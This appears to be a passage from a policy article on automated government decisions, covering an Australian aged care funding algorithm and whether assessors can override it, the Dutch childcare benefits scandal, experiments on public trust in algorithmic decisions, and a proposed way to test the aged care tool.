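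The bill has its own weakness. As Aged Care Insite describes it, assessors could overrule the tool only when it had understated someone's needs, so every override would raise costs or move a person up the queue. If assessors raised one in ten of 100,000 people by one level, at $5,300 to $20,000 each, this would cost $53 million to $200 million a year. That is less than half a percent of the $44 billion aged care budget, but nobody knows whether one in ten is a realistic rate. The department could help by publishing how often assessors used the old override, and in which direction.

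The bill has not become law, and the government has a majority in the House of Representatives. In response to Anderson's report, Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, conceded that the system "isn't always getting it right". They also announced an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms, which is due to report in the first half of 2027.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

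Giving officials back the power to change results would not be enough by itself. In the Netherlands, officials took part in thousands of decisions that ruined families, and the government resigned over them on 15 January 2021.

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance, and parents added their own contribution and paid the childcare provider. After highly publicised fraud cases, the authority pursued parents aggressively, demanding that many repay tens of thousands of euros, often over small gaps in their paperwork. Families lost homes and jobs. A parliamentary committee published its findings in December 2020 as *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice").

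The risk model, the law and the officials each did separate harm.

The model scored applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores by hand. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explained that officials who received a high-scoring file got no information about why the score was high. An official who knows only that a family scored high may take an ordinary missing receipt as confirmation that the family is suspicious.

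The authority and the courts applied the law in a way that made small faults ruinous. Suppose a mother received €9,000 in benefit towards childcare costing €10,500 and owed the other €1,500 herself, but could prove that she had paid only €1,200 of that. If her benefit had been reduced in proportion to the costs she could not prove, she would have had to repay about €257. Under the all-or-nothing reading, she had to repay the whole €9,000. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, upheld that reading until October 2019, so before then she could appeal, get a careful hearing from experienced judges, and still owe the same amount.

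Officials harmed parents in ways that required neither a score nor a strict law. They stopped benefits for whole groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agency the parents used. The National Ombudsman criticised their treatment of 232 such families in a 2017 report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play*. Officials also labelled parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which disqualified them from affordable repayment plans. An internal legal adviser warned in 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but senior officials did not act on the advice.

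The strict law probably did the most financial damage. If the authority had switched off the model, fewer foreign parents would have come under suspicion, but the group investigations would have continued, and anyone with a missing receipt would still have owed the full amount. If the law had been proportionate from the start, the model would still have discriminated in choosing whom to check, but most of those people would have faced small debts. The effects of the law, the model and the group investigations can't be separated exactly, because the officials who applied the law also chose how harshly to read it.

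The Dutch officials could open a file, ask a parent for a receipt and decide that nothing was wrong. Australia's aged care assessors have no comparable power. But many of the Dutch officials worked in a system that rewarded them for finding fraud, under rules that gave them little reason to be lenient. Giving aged care assessors an override could fail in a similar way if, for example, managers questioned every assessor who raised a funding level and none who left it alone.

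### Whether disclosure or a human makes people accept a decision

Researchers have tested how people react to automated government decisions by giving them invented cases and varying the details. Most of these experiments measure opinions about decisions that are imaginary or affect somebody else, so they are weak evidence of how a person who has lost a benefit would react.

Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) compares how two kinds of openness affect trust. Participants read about a refused visa or a suspicion of welfare fraud. Some were told that outsiders could inspect the algorithm, and some were given an explanation of its result. The explanation increased trust more than access did, and some of the added trust extended to the official involved. The effects differed between the two cases, so an explanation may help in one service and do little in another.

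This fits the aged care dispute reasonably well. The department's 6 October publication gave experts some access to the algorithm. The man with Parkinson's would be more interested in an explanation such as "We placed you on level 4 because the assessor recorded that you can shower without help", which would also let him correct the assessor's record.

Human involvement can also raise trust. In a 2021 article, Naomi Aoki described an online experiment in Japan about using AI to prepare nursing care plans. People trusted the plans more when they were assured that humans were still involved in the decisions. The type of decision matters too. Rosanna Nagtegaal, also in 2021, asked public employees about decisions that managers might hand to an algorithm. They considered the algorithm fairer for simple decisions and a person fairer for complex ones, so people might accept a program that compares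 Reid's earnings with $700 more readily than one that judges how much care a person with Parkinson's needs.

In a 2020 experiment by Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu, participants rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this effect was larger than that of being told the algorithm was strongly biased against some groups. A satisfaction survey of people whom the aged care tool placed on level 8 would therefore be a poor measure of the tool's accuracy.

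None of these experiments shows that trust is deserved. Aoki's participants responded to an assurance that humans were involved, and an agency can give that assurance even when its reviewer is only nominal. The agency would gain public confidence at first, then lose it when people discovered how little the reviewer could do. Ruston criticized such an assurance after Anderson's report, saying "You cannot tell Australians a qualified human is in control" when no assessor can overrule the result. The experiments do not test how people react to that discovery, which matters most to a minister.

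### What would count as evidence

In August 2025, after finding that the government's system for penalising job seekers had cancelled payments unlawfully, the Commonwealth Ombudsman urged all agencies to make automated decisions "subject to ongoing testing and assurance" (*Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF*, 2025). Three months later, the health department began using the aged care tool, although it had not tested the algorithm's current version to the Ombudsman's satisfaction.

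The independent review could supply some of the missing evidence without waiting years. It could randomly select 300 recent assessments and have two experienced clinicians separately visit each person and choose a funding level without seeing the algorithm's result. If the clinicians agreed with each other in 70% of cases and the algorithm agreed with each of them in 68%, the algorithm would be behaving much like another clinician, and the department's case for consistency would be strong. If the algorithm agreed with them in only 45% of cases and its funding levels were usually lower, that would support the complaint that it underestimates need.

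Clinicians who agree on what care a person needs might both be wrong, so the review would also have to follow up some people after six months to see who had fallen, gone into hospital or left money unspent. It should report results separately for conditions that vary during the day, such as Parkinson's and dementia.

Even an algorithm that matched the clinicians would get some people wrong, so good test results would not satisfy the demand for someone who can correct individual cases. An override would not satisfy the demand for evidence either, because a family seldom knows that a parent should have been on level 5, and an assessor may not notice. For the review route that opens in January, the department could publish each quarter how many cases assessors referred, how many it refused to consider as not exceptional, how many results it changed and how long people waited. If the same condition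 kept recurring in the changed results, the department would know which question on the form to rewrite.
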